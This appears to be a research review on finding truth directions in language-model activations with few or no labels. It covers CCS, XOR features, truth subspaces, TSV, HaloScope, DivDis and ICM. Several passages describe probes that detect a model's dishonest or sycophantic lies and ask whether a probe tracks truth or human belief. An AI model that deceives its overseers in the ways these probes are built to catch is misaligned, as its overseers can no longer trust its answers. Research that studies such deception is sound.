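The XOR of two yes-no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". If a model represents two features along separate directions, their four combinations sit at the corners of a square, and XOR is "yes" at two opposite corners. No straight line separates those corners from the other two, so a linear probe can read the XOR only if the model represents it along a direction of its own. Rohin Shah, a co-author of Farquhar's, claimed that language models have such directions even for pairs of features whose XOR has no obvious use. Sam Marks thought the claim absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but he reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right.

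An XOR of truth with another feature passes the CCS consistency test if the feature, such as "the question is about a company", has the same value in both halves of a contrast pair. Truth changes from one half to the other, so the XOR changes too. If a model represented the XORs of truth with every subset of 10 such features, there would be 1,024 candidates for the truth direction, and with 20 features about a million.

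In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS probes often learned the answers of the anti-capitalist Alice, which are the XOR of truth with "about a company". Human belief is likewise the XOR of truth with "humans are wrong about this". If Marks's result extends to such features, a model that represents both the truth and where humans go wrong will also have a human-belief direction.

The XOR of truth with a feature differs from truth on exactly the statements that have the feature, so the rarer the feature, the more labels on randomly chosen statements it takes to tell the two apart.

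Participants in the discussion offered reasons to expect a much smaller number in practice. One comment on Marks's post suggests that XORs are a side effect of interference between features, which occurs because a model packs more features into its activations than there are dimensions. XORs of many features might then be weak, and CCS would seldom find them because it favors directions along which activations vary widely. Marks objected that nobody had explained why basic features should be more prominent than XORs.

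### Truth subspaces

Research since 2025 has mostly used labels to find truth directions, so it does not count how many directions pass the CCS test. It does show that several directions can predict truth on one set of statements and fail on another.

Negation is the clearest case. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to pairs of true and false affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. In effect, it tracks the XOR of truth and negation. A direction fitted to both kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones.

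Vicidomini's method finds the direction along which the two halves of its sentence pairs differ most. It needs labels only to settle the direction's sign, but someone must know the facts to write the pairs. When the pairs mixed affirmative and negated sentences, the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the negation direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

A direction that separates true from false only in affirmative statements may be less of a problem in more capable models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple affirmative facts gave inverted answers on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but generalized well in the middle layers. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), the direction for affirmative statements and the direction for statements in general become more similar as models become more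 capable.

*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) counted directions by their effect on the model's behavior. Yu and colleagues searched for sets of mutually orthogonal directions whose removal makes a model call true statements false. They required mixtures of the directions with positive weights, which form a "cone", to have the same effect. On simple facts about cities, chemical elements and animals, removing a random mixture drawn from a five-dimensional cone flipped 100% of correct answers in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 97.3% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27.1% with five. Only one axis of each cone had any overlap with the difference of means. But Yu and colleagues optimized all five directions to produce the same effect on the same kinds of fact, so the cones are not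 evidence of five features that disagree.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that 16 open models have signals for true and false that are not mirror images of each other. The models also have a third signal for statements they have no basis for judging, such as one about an invented town. CCS rewards a probe for confidently calling one half of every pair true, so it pushes each candidate to do this even for statements the model can't judge. Disagreements between candidates on those statements would be weak evidence about which one tracks the model's knowledge.

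Two studies appear to conflict over whether one direction works for every kind of statement. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven question-answering datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but the biology and mathematics probes fell outside this group. Probes trained on six datasets did poorly on the seventh.

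Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a shared direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly, because training on one domain may fail to find it. They applied a labeled counterpart of recursive CCS to Llama-3.3-70B, which trains a probe on all domains at once, removes its direction, trains another, and so on. The domains ranged from definitions and logic to ethics and deception. Five mutually orthogonal directions each worked well across all these domains, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test of lying about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they found others that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the rest.

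A domain-specific direction and a shared one can look equally good on labels from a single domain. Ying and colleagues found this problem with sycophantic lying, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on ordinary statements had an almost perfect AUROC on their own domain but only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Training on all domains together fixed this.

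### How many of them disagree

Ying and colleagues also show why orthogonality is a poor guide to disagreement. Probes trained on definitions and on empirical facts had a cosine similarity near zero, yet the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical facts. They therefore used a different measure for two probe directions w_A and w_B:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test statements. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those statements. Across pairs of datasets, this correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The two measures differ because activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, and probes can differ along the rest without changing their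 classifications.

This correlation, ρ, gives a rough disagreement rate without any labels. If two probes' scores jointly follow a bell curve and each probe's cutoff between true and false is its average score, the probes disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of statements. That is 6% for ρ = 0.98, 14% for 0.9 and 33% for 0.5.

No published study appears to have measured how often the directions that CCS finds disagree with one another. Roger measured the accuracy of his 20 directions but not how often they disagreed, which Burns asked for in reply. The work on subspaces measures transfer between labeled probes. The experiments with Alice show that CCS can find at least two directions that give different answers, but the researchers had deliberately introduced one of them.

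A researcher could make this measurement with little compute by running recursive CCS for 20 rounds, applying every probe to a large unlabeled set, and counting probes that almost never disagree as one candidate. The choice of statements would largely determine the result. Roger's datasets contain questions that people had already answered and that a probe trained on labels could solve, so truth and human belief nearly coincide on them. Twenty directions that agreed on those datasets could still disagree on negated sentences, common misconceptions, or questions too hard for people to answer.

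## Experiments that train truth probes on few labels

Most experiments on label counts fit a probe's weights to labeled statements and measure its accuracy on new ones, rather than choosing among existing candidate directions. They are still relevant to that choice because fitting also selects one direction from the many that match the labels. A few hundred labels are usually enough when the new statements come from the same dataset. For accuracy on other kinds of statements, the variety of the labeled statements matters much more than their number.

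### Ten labels from each of 41 datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, including news summaries, sentiment and trivia. Each example joined a prompt to a correct or an incorrect answer. When a dataset had no wrong answers, they usually had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write convincing ones. They held out three tasks with eight datasets (short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion) for testing.

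The experiments began with the common practice of training on a single dataset, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A logistic regression probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly, but it averaged 54% on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy both on TruthfulQA and on the test datasets, so the probe was less accurate than the model's own judgment outside TruthfulQA.

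Liu and colleagues then trained on the 41 datasets from the other 14 tasks. Accuracy on the three unseen tasks rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with mass-mean probing, compared with 65% for asking the model. Mass-mean probing reached 77% on Mistral-7B and 74% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it was only about one point better than asking.

Liu and colleagues cut the training examples from as many as 800 per dataset to 10, and accuracy stayed about the same. Across the 41 datasets, this reduced the total from as many as 32,800 labels to 410. Those 410 labels served only to fit the probe's weights. Liu and colleagues used another 100 labeled examples per dataset, 4,100 in all, to choose which attention heads the probe should read, and they tuned two other settings on further labeled data. Someone with only 410 labels would need another way to choose the heads and settings.

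Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, up to all 14. Each added task also brought more examples, but an 80-fold increase in examples per dataset had made little difference, so most of the gain must have come from the variety of tasks.

They take the result as evidence that one direction tracks truth across tasks. But a direction that tracks something merely related to truth, such as how plausible an answer sounds, could also reach 70% accuracy. Adding labels from the test datasets raised logistic regression's accuracy to 79%, so those labels gave the probe useful information that the 41 other datasets had not.

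### Accuracy against the number of labels

Liu and colleagues note that two studies from 2023 had already trained probes successfully on limited data. Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which finds truth directions in attention heads and shifts the activations along them while the model generates text. They worked mainly with TruthfulQA, so their result shows that few labels are enough within that dataset, but not that the direction works elsewhere. Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which extracts directions for concepts such as honesty and uses them to steer a model.

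Several studies from 2026 report how accuracy changes with the number of labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* applies a form of mass-mean probing to right and wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions. With 50 questions of four answers each, or 200 labels, the resulting direction picked the right answer 60.6% of the time on Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 67.8% of the time on Gemma-2-2B. Fifty questions were enough to reach the method's limit, since doubling the number left accuracy unchanged on Qwen and lowered it slightly, to 65.6%, on Gemma. When the same kind of direction had to judge single answers instead of comparing four, its AUROC was only 0.693.

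The wrong answers were essential. Choosing options with a direction computed from right and blank answers was less accurate than choosing them with the model's own probabilities, because that direction mainly reflected whether an answer was given.

Detectors of hallucination (false or unsupported output) also come close to their best performance with few labels. The detector in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), which uses spectral features instead of raw activations, had an AUROC of 0.84 with 100 labels and 0.86 with the full training set. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images, and its detector reached 0.936 with 50 labeled tokens of each kind, about three points below its best. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) obtained AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 with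 about 280 labels per dataset, but always trained and tested within the same dataset.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a reason. In their paired examples, most of the difference between correct and hallucinated answers is a shift of the average activation, and an average takes few examples to estimate. Suppose that true and false statements form two round clouds in d dimensions, with their centers Δ standard deviations apart. Mass-mean probing on n true and n false statements gives a direction that is slightly off, and its AUROC is roughly

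Φ(Δ² / √(2Δ² + 4d/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take d = 100, since Ying and colleagues found that activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100 dimensions, and choose Δ so that unlimited labels would give 0.97. Then 10 labels of each kind give 0.83, 50 give 0.93, and 500 give almost the full 0.97. This is close to the curve for the image model. The calculation holds just as well if the two clouds are far apart because of some other feature that goes along with truth in the dataset.

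Wu and Wei (2026) start from that possibility in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, which measures the most extensive label curves so far. They found that on many public safety datasets, a classifier that only looks at which words occur can recover the labels, so probes come close to their best performance with as few as 32 examples. If the hallucination datasets have the same weakness, the early plateaus on them provide little evidence about truth.

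Wu and Wei built a truth dataset from pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". Each false answer is the true answer for someone else, so no answer by itself indicates that a statement is false. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, and the relations used for testing never appear in training. Two of the test relations still contain a spelling cue. For example, the correct given name often repeats part of the person's full name.

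They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and 1,000,000 labels. With 32 labels, every Qwen2.5 model was close to chance. The error, defined as 1 − AUROC, then falls toward a floor that depends on the model:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · D₀/(D + D₀)

Here D is the number of labels, and D₀ is the number needed to get halfway from chance to the floor. For a probe that reads every layer and every token, D₀ is 8,200 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 240 for the 72-billion-parameter one. By this formula, it takes about 45,000 labels to come within 0.05 of the floor for the small model and about 1,900 for the large one. The floor is also lower for the large model, at 0.056 compared with 0.18 for the small one.

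Larger models therefore need fewer labels and end up with better probes. D₀ falls roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large needs about half as many labels. In the same fit, Qwen3.5 models have a D₀ about one eighth that of Qwen2.5 models of equal size, so newer models may need even fewer labels.

A simpler probe, such as a linear one that reads one layer at the last token, also needs fewer labels to approach its floor, but that floor is usually higher. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the single-layer probe did better below about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe did better above that.

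| Study | Labels | Score | Score with more labels | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 410 (plus 4,100 to choose heads) | about 70% accuracy | about the same with up to 32,800 | unseen tasks |
| *Correctness Is a Direction*, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 200 | 61% accuracy | 61% with 400 | same dataset |
| *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* | 100 | AUROC 0.84 | 0.86 | same dataset |
| *Role-Break in Attention Heads* | 100 | AUROC 0.94 | 0.97 | same dataset |
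| Wu and Wei, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | AUROC about 0.72 | 0.94 with 1,000,000 | unseen relations |

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied the case where labels of one kind are scarce. They trained probes to detect dishonest answers with only 1 to 10 dishonest examples. Using 340 honest examples, rather than as many as there were dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of their best probes by 0.055 on average. This advantage almost disappeared with 50 or more dishonest examples. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie, so their probes detect lying rather than false statements in general.

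### Why variety helps more than number

The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, so a probe could score well by treating familiar-sounding claims as false. In a trivia dataset, the familiar-sounding answer is more often right. Adding more TruthfulQA labels cannot correct a probe trained only on that dataset, because familiar-sounding claims there are almost always false. A few labels from a dataset where familiar-sounding claims are often true are enough to show whether the probe relies on familiarity instead of truth.

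A simple calculation shows why ten labels per dataset can do about as well as 800. Suppose there are 1,000 rival features, and each has an even chance of matching truth perfectly in any given dataset, independently of the other datasets. With one dataset, about 500 rivals would match truth perfectly, so even unlimited labels couldn't rule them out. With fifteen datasets, there is less than a 5% chance that any rival matches truth in all of them. If a rival is unrelated to truth in a dataset, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with all ten labels, so the other 790 labels would rule out almost no more rivals.

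Real datasets are not independent, since many contain the same kind of exam question or come from the same websites. A probe trained on all of them can still rely on a cue they share. This may partly explain why Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on six question-answering datasets did poorly on a seventh, whereas Liu and colleagues had some success with 41 datasets of many kinds.

The source of the labels also mattered in other experiments. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, a direction fitted to 50 science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points over the model's own probabilities in three small models. A direction fitted to 50 TruthfulQA questions improved it by 38 to 45 points. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a text, the science direction was 11 to 27 points less accurate than the model's probabilities. *Stress-Testing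 LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several published lie detectors, all linear probes, and finds that they differ mainly in the make-up of their training data.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the effect of extra examples that add little variety by having GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails modeled on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated emails.

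Even with varied training labels, a probe can fail on the statements that matter. Ying and colleagues tested their all-domain probes only on the domains that supplied the training labels, so those probes might fail on other domains. One of their probes for unusual kinds of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

### Negated and reworded statements

Negation is an easy test of variety because it keeps the facts and changes only the form of the sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a lenient standard. Probes for the 8-billion-parameter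 model also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three of the topics.

The format of an answer can affect a truth probe as much as its content does. *Correctness Is a Direction* took the direction found with short exam answers and used it to choose among five answers the model had written to each trivia question. This gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly worse than the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%.

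Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether such failures come from the probe or from the model. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging them into the word order of the film character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements and tested them on statements altered in the same way. If the original probes had failed only because they learned the wrong cue from clean sentences, the new probes would succeed.

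The probes did not fully recover. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original version of a simple true-or-false dataset. Its AUROC fell steadily as the statements became less like ordinary text, which Haller and colleagues measured by the probability the model assigned to the wording. The same happened with four datasets and four model families, and even with questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form. Some of the decline may come from the alterations, since a typo can make a name unreadable. But labeling oddly worded statements cannot repair a probe if the model no longer separates the true ones from the false ones.

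Larger Llama models were no more robust in these tests, and perhaps less so, whereas larger models did better in the negation experiments. The negation experiments used ordinary English and tested whether a direction learned from one sentence form works for another, while Haller and colleagues tested whether any direction works once the wording becomes strange.

### Labels that people already accept

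All the truth labels in these experiments are answers that people already accept. Wu and Wei took theirs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and Liu and colleagues took theirs from the answer keys of existing benchmarks. A probe that tracks what informed people believe would match these labels as well as a truth probe does, so even a million labels or 41 datasets can't distinguish the two. TruthfulQA is only a partial exception. It separates truth from popular misconceptions, but its answer key is still what better-informed people believe.

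Testing on unseen tasks or relations does not help, because people decided those answers too. Liu and colleagues' 70% on new tasks is evidence that a direction works across subjects and formats, but not that it works on statements that people get wrong or cannot judge. Adding unlabeled statements, or training on easy statements and testing on hard ones, changes the experiment, but the labels still come from people.

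Mistakes in an answer key favor the human-belief direction. If 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, a perfect truth probe scores 99% and a probe that reproduces the accepted answers scores 100%, so selecting the higher-scoring probe would discard the truth probe.

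## Experiments that combine few labels with unlabeled statements

Unlabeled statements are easy to produce because a language model can write as many as a researcher wants. Researchers have combined them with small sets of labels in two ways. Some train a classifier on the labeled statements, use it to predict labels for many others, and retrain it on those predictions. This has improved hallucination detectors by 0.03 to 0.05 AUROC compared with using the same labels alone. Others use unlabeled data to find several classifiers that make different predictions, then use the labels to choose one. This has cut the number of labels needed in image experiments by a factor of more than 30, but nobody appears to have tried it on truth probes.

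### Spreading 32 labels over unlabeled answers

In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a hallucination detector with 32 labels. An ordinary probe reads a model's activations unchanged, but their method, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), changes them first. It adds the same vector to every token's activations at an intermediate layer, then reads the last token's activations at the final layer. Training adjusts the vector so that true and hallucinated answers form two separate clusters in those final-layer activations.

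Training starts with the 32 labeled answers. Each class has a prototype, which is roughly the average position of its answers after scaling them to length 1. The detector compares an answer r with the truthful prototype μ_T and the hallucinated prototype μ_H:

p(truthful) = e^(10 μ_T · r) / [e^(10 μ_T · r) + e^(10 μ_H · r)]

An answer with a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the truthful prototype and 0.4 with the other has a 0.88 probability of being truthful. Training changes the vector to raise the probability of the correct label for each of the 32 answers, and moves the prototypes along with the clusters.

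The detector then gives the unlabeled answers provisional labels, called pseudo-labels. Labeling each answer by its nearest prototype could put almost all of them in one class, so TSV labels them all together using optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of things with the least total mismatch. It requires each class to have the same share as among the 32 labeled answers. If 20 of those 32 were hallucinated, 62.5% of the unlabeled answers would have to be labeled hallucinated.

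Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so a filter keeps only the 128 answers on which the pseudo-label and the detector's probability agree most closely. On TruthfulQA, 95.3% of the pseudo-labels it kept were correct. The detector then trains again on the 32 labeled and 128 pseudo-labeled answers.

The table shows AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. "Full supervision" means training TSV with a correct label on every training answer.

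| Dataset | Labels | Labels alone | With unlabeled answers | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 32 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 (about 510 labels) |
| SciQ | 64 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 (about 650) |
| NQ Open | 64 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 (about 2,600) |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 (about 7,400) |

Using the unlabeled answers closed between half and nearly three quarters of the gap to full supervision. Park and colleagues also varied the number of labels on TruthfulQA. The detector came close to full supervision with 32 or 64 labels but was clearly worse with 8.

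Unlabeled answers can sharpen the two clusters but can't correct them if they track something other than truth, because every pseudo-label comes from a detector trained on the same 32 labels. A rival feature that differs from truth on 10% of statements has only a 3% chance of matching all 32 labels, but one that differs on 2% has a 52% chance. The confidence filter probably makes this worse, because answers on which truth and the rival feature conflict are likely to fall between the clusters, where the filter discards them.

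A vector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, which is some evidence that it tracks more than TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions. The labels are approximate because a program labeled an answer truthful if it found the answer similar enough to a reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751.

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), a forerunner of TSV, trains on no labeled examples. It finds the directions along which a model's unlabeled answers vary most, on the assumption that most answers are true and that hallucinated ones lie far from the center, at either end of those directions. It then uses a distance cutoff to split the answers into two sets and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. On TruthfulQA answers by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with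 0.810 for full supervision.

TSV reached 0.809 on the same model, so its 32 labels added only about 0.02 over HaloScope. On Llama-3.1-8B, HaloScope reached only 0.706, and TSV's advantage grew to 0.14. HaloScope uses an assumption about outliers, instead of a label, to decide which group is false. That assumption fails when something other than falsehood produces the outliers.

### Finding candidates first and choosing afterwards

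DivDis, the method by Lee and colleagues that trains several disagreeing classifiers, is meant for labeled data that fit more than one rule. In one test, every labeled photograph shows a waterbird against a water background or a landbird against a land background, so a classifier can label them all correctly using only the background. The unlabeled photographs also include waterbirds against land and landbirds against water.

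DivDis trains one network with two output layers, called heads, and each head must classify the labeled photographs correctly. A penalty on the unlabeled photographs increases with the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other and is zero when they are independent. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head that always gives the opposite answer disagrees completely but relies on the same feature. An optional third term in the loss keeps a head from giving every photograph the same label.

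The researcher then ranks the unlabeled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree, labels the top few (16 by default), and keeps the head that gets the most right.

On the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 7.0% with ordinary training and 82.4% with DivDis. In this test and a similar one with photographs of celebrities, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two other methods did with 128 labels. One of those methods added the labeled photographs to the training set, and the other used them to retrain only the network's last layer. In a third test, which paired images of digits with images of vehicles, one label on an image the heads disagreed on was enough to find the better head, while labeling images at random took about 32 labels.

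Their one language task gave a similar result. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the labeled examples, contradictions always occurred with words such as "never" and "nothing". Accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.8% to 71.5%.

The saving in labels depends on having candidates that differ. When Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary classifiers independently and used labels to choose between them, accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs was 36.0%. Both classifiers had learned mainly the background, so neither was a good choice. Repeated CCS runs may have the same weakness, since Roger found that they converge on roughly the same direction.

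Benoit and colleagues later showed that such methods are sensitive to the choice of unlabeled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature matched the right answer on half of the unlabeled examples, and a related method, D-BAT, worked best when the feature never matched it. Other proportions lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network architecture or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve it. They assumed that the best classifier is always picked, so these losses come from poor candidates, and more labels for choosing among them would not recover the lost accuracy.

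This could be a serious problem for truth probes. Suppose that truth and human belief agree on 95% of the unlabeled statements, and that half of all statements are true. Their mutual information is then 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. If one head had learned human belief, the penalty would push the other away from truth, toward a feature that matches human belief only half the time. To avoid this, a researcher would need unlabeled statements that people get wrong about half the time, and those are hard to collect without knowing the truth.

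No published work appears to have tested the full design on truth probes, in which candidate probes are compared on unlabeled statements and the statements they disagree on are then labeled. The closest is an experiment in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which combined many ready-made directions into a weighted sum but used labels on easy statements rather than contested ones. When the task was to judge the truth of political claims, one such combination avoided tracking political leaning, but the approach did not help reliably on other tasks.

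A version for many candidates would also need a better way to pick statements. DivDis chooses all of its statements at once, by total disagreement among the heads. With four heads, heads 1 and 2 could agree with each other and disagree with heads 3 and 4 on all of the top 16 statements, so the labels could not distinguish head 1 from head 2. Choosing each statement after seeing the previous label would avoid this.

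### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues dispensed with labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that gets the highest score from a pretrained language model:

score = α · Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label from a prompt containing all the other labeled statements. Simple rules define the contradictions. For example, two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct. Without the contradiction term, the model could score well by giving every statement the same label. The constant α, between 20 and 50, balances the two parts.

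Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with eight statements and random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and computes the new score. It keeps every change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T falls from 10 to about 1 over several thousand steps. A change that lowers the score by 1 point is therefore kept about 90% of the time at the start and a little under 40% of the time at the end.

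Fine-tuning Llama models on ICM's labels gave 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA and 77.0% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% and 78.1% for correct labels. On Alpaca, which asks which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, ICM reached 68.0% and crowdsourced human labels 65.5%. When the task was to guess whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, ICM reached about 80%, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

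Unlike a CCS probe, ICM does not need a label to determine which of its two answers means true, because its prompt asks in words whether a claim is true or false. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, its accuracy fell only moderately.

The prompt doesn't always indicate which concept is wanted. In the poem test, Wen and colleagues asked the model only which poem was better, while the hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun. Nothing in the pretrained model links the two, so ICM could only guess. If the hidden preference were one of 1,000 unrelated rules, any two of which agreed on half of the pairs, labels on 15 randomly chosen pairs would identify it with 97% probability.

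ICM's mistakes also differ from random labeling errors. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the corrupted labels worked much worse as examples in a prompt. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's errors follow a feature inside the model. That makes its labels risky for choosing among candidate directions, because a direction that tracks the same feature would match the labels better than the truth direction would.

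### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. They took the performance gap between asking the untrained model directly and giving it many correctly labeled examples in the prompt, and measured how much of that gap each part closed. Examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of it. Much of ICM's improvement therefore doesn't depend on information about which statements are true, because even randomly labeled examples show the model the format and the kind of task.

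The starting accuracy was also artificially low because the prompts in the original experiments ended with a stray space. After that space, the model mostly predicted numbers rather than words, and removing it improved accuracy.

Two of ICM's components, bootstrapping and making the predictions logically consistent, together closed 83 to 100% of the gap without any search for labels that predict one another. Bootstrapping may still favor such labels indirectly, because it uses the model's predictions from one round as the labeled examples in the next. A probe based on mutual predictability performed about as well as CCS. The researchers attributed this to both methods looking for a wide margin between two groups of activations, so mutual predictability may be no better than CCS's confidence term at picking out truth.

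Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required true labels to detect it.

Correct labels also regained their advantage with more data. When the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by roughly 10 points. The label-free methods mostly did not improve or fell to near chance. ICM itself was too slow to test at this size.

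*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It argues that ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models all maximize, exactly or approximately, the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to its own answers. They succeed when that model already approximates the process that produced the correct answers well. Pretraining has to supply the information that labels would otherwise provide, so the paper calls the whole training pipeline semi-supervised.

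### Labels hidden in unsupervised results

Known answers can influence a label-free result without being counted as labels. For example, Burns and colleagues chose the sign of a CCS probe by its test accuracy. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they likewise gave CCS its better sign, and also its best layer. These choices can make a useless probe look slightly informative. CCS scored 53.0% on the 933 Alpaca test comparisons, but the best of ten independent layers, each with its better sign, would average about 53% even if no layer carried any information about Alpaca.

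The other methods also use labels to choose a layer. Du and colleagues used 100 labeled validation questions to choose HaloScope's layer, number of directions and cutoff. Park and colleagues also used 100 to choose a layer and other settings, so their detector for TruthfulQA needed 132 labels rather than 32. Canavan and colleagues used the layer on which CCS performed best on ordinary GSM8K problems.

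The layer can determine which feature a probe finds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onward, even in layers where they gave inverted answers on negated facts. A few labels on negated facts can therefore rule out those layers when labels on affirmative facts can't.

A consistency rule can also give away information about the correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that ICM's rule for TruthfulQA required answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their correct labels match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all false. Four answers allow 16 combinations of labels, but the rule leaves only two, all true or all false. The rule therefore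 gives as much information as three labels, and a model that recognizes one answer as false can infer that the other three are too. This rule helped ICM reach 90.9% on TruthfulQA.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, used labels for only part of their method. They recorded a model's activations for the same input under different instructions, such as answering "Yes" or "No" instead of "A" or "B". The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which they could find without labels. Removing those directions from a probe made it less dependent on wording, and raised its AUROC from 0.650 to 0.802 when the question changed from whether an answer was correct to whether it was incorrect. The main probe was a mass-mean probe fitted to benchmark labels, so the method still needed labels to choose the probe's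 direction.

| Method | Labels counted | Other use of known answers |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, original experiments | 0 | sign; balanced training sets |
| CCS, as a comparison for ICM | 0 | sign; layer |
| HaloScope | 0 | 100 labels for the layer, number of directions and cutoff |
| TSV on TruthfulQA | 32 | 100 labels for the layer and other settings |
| ICM on TruthfulQA | 0 | consistency rule |

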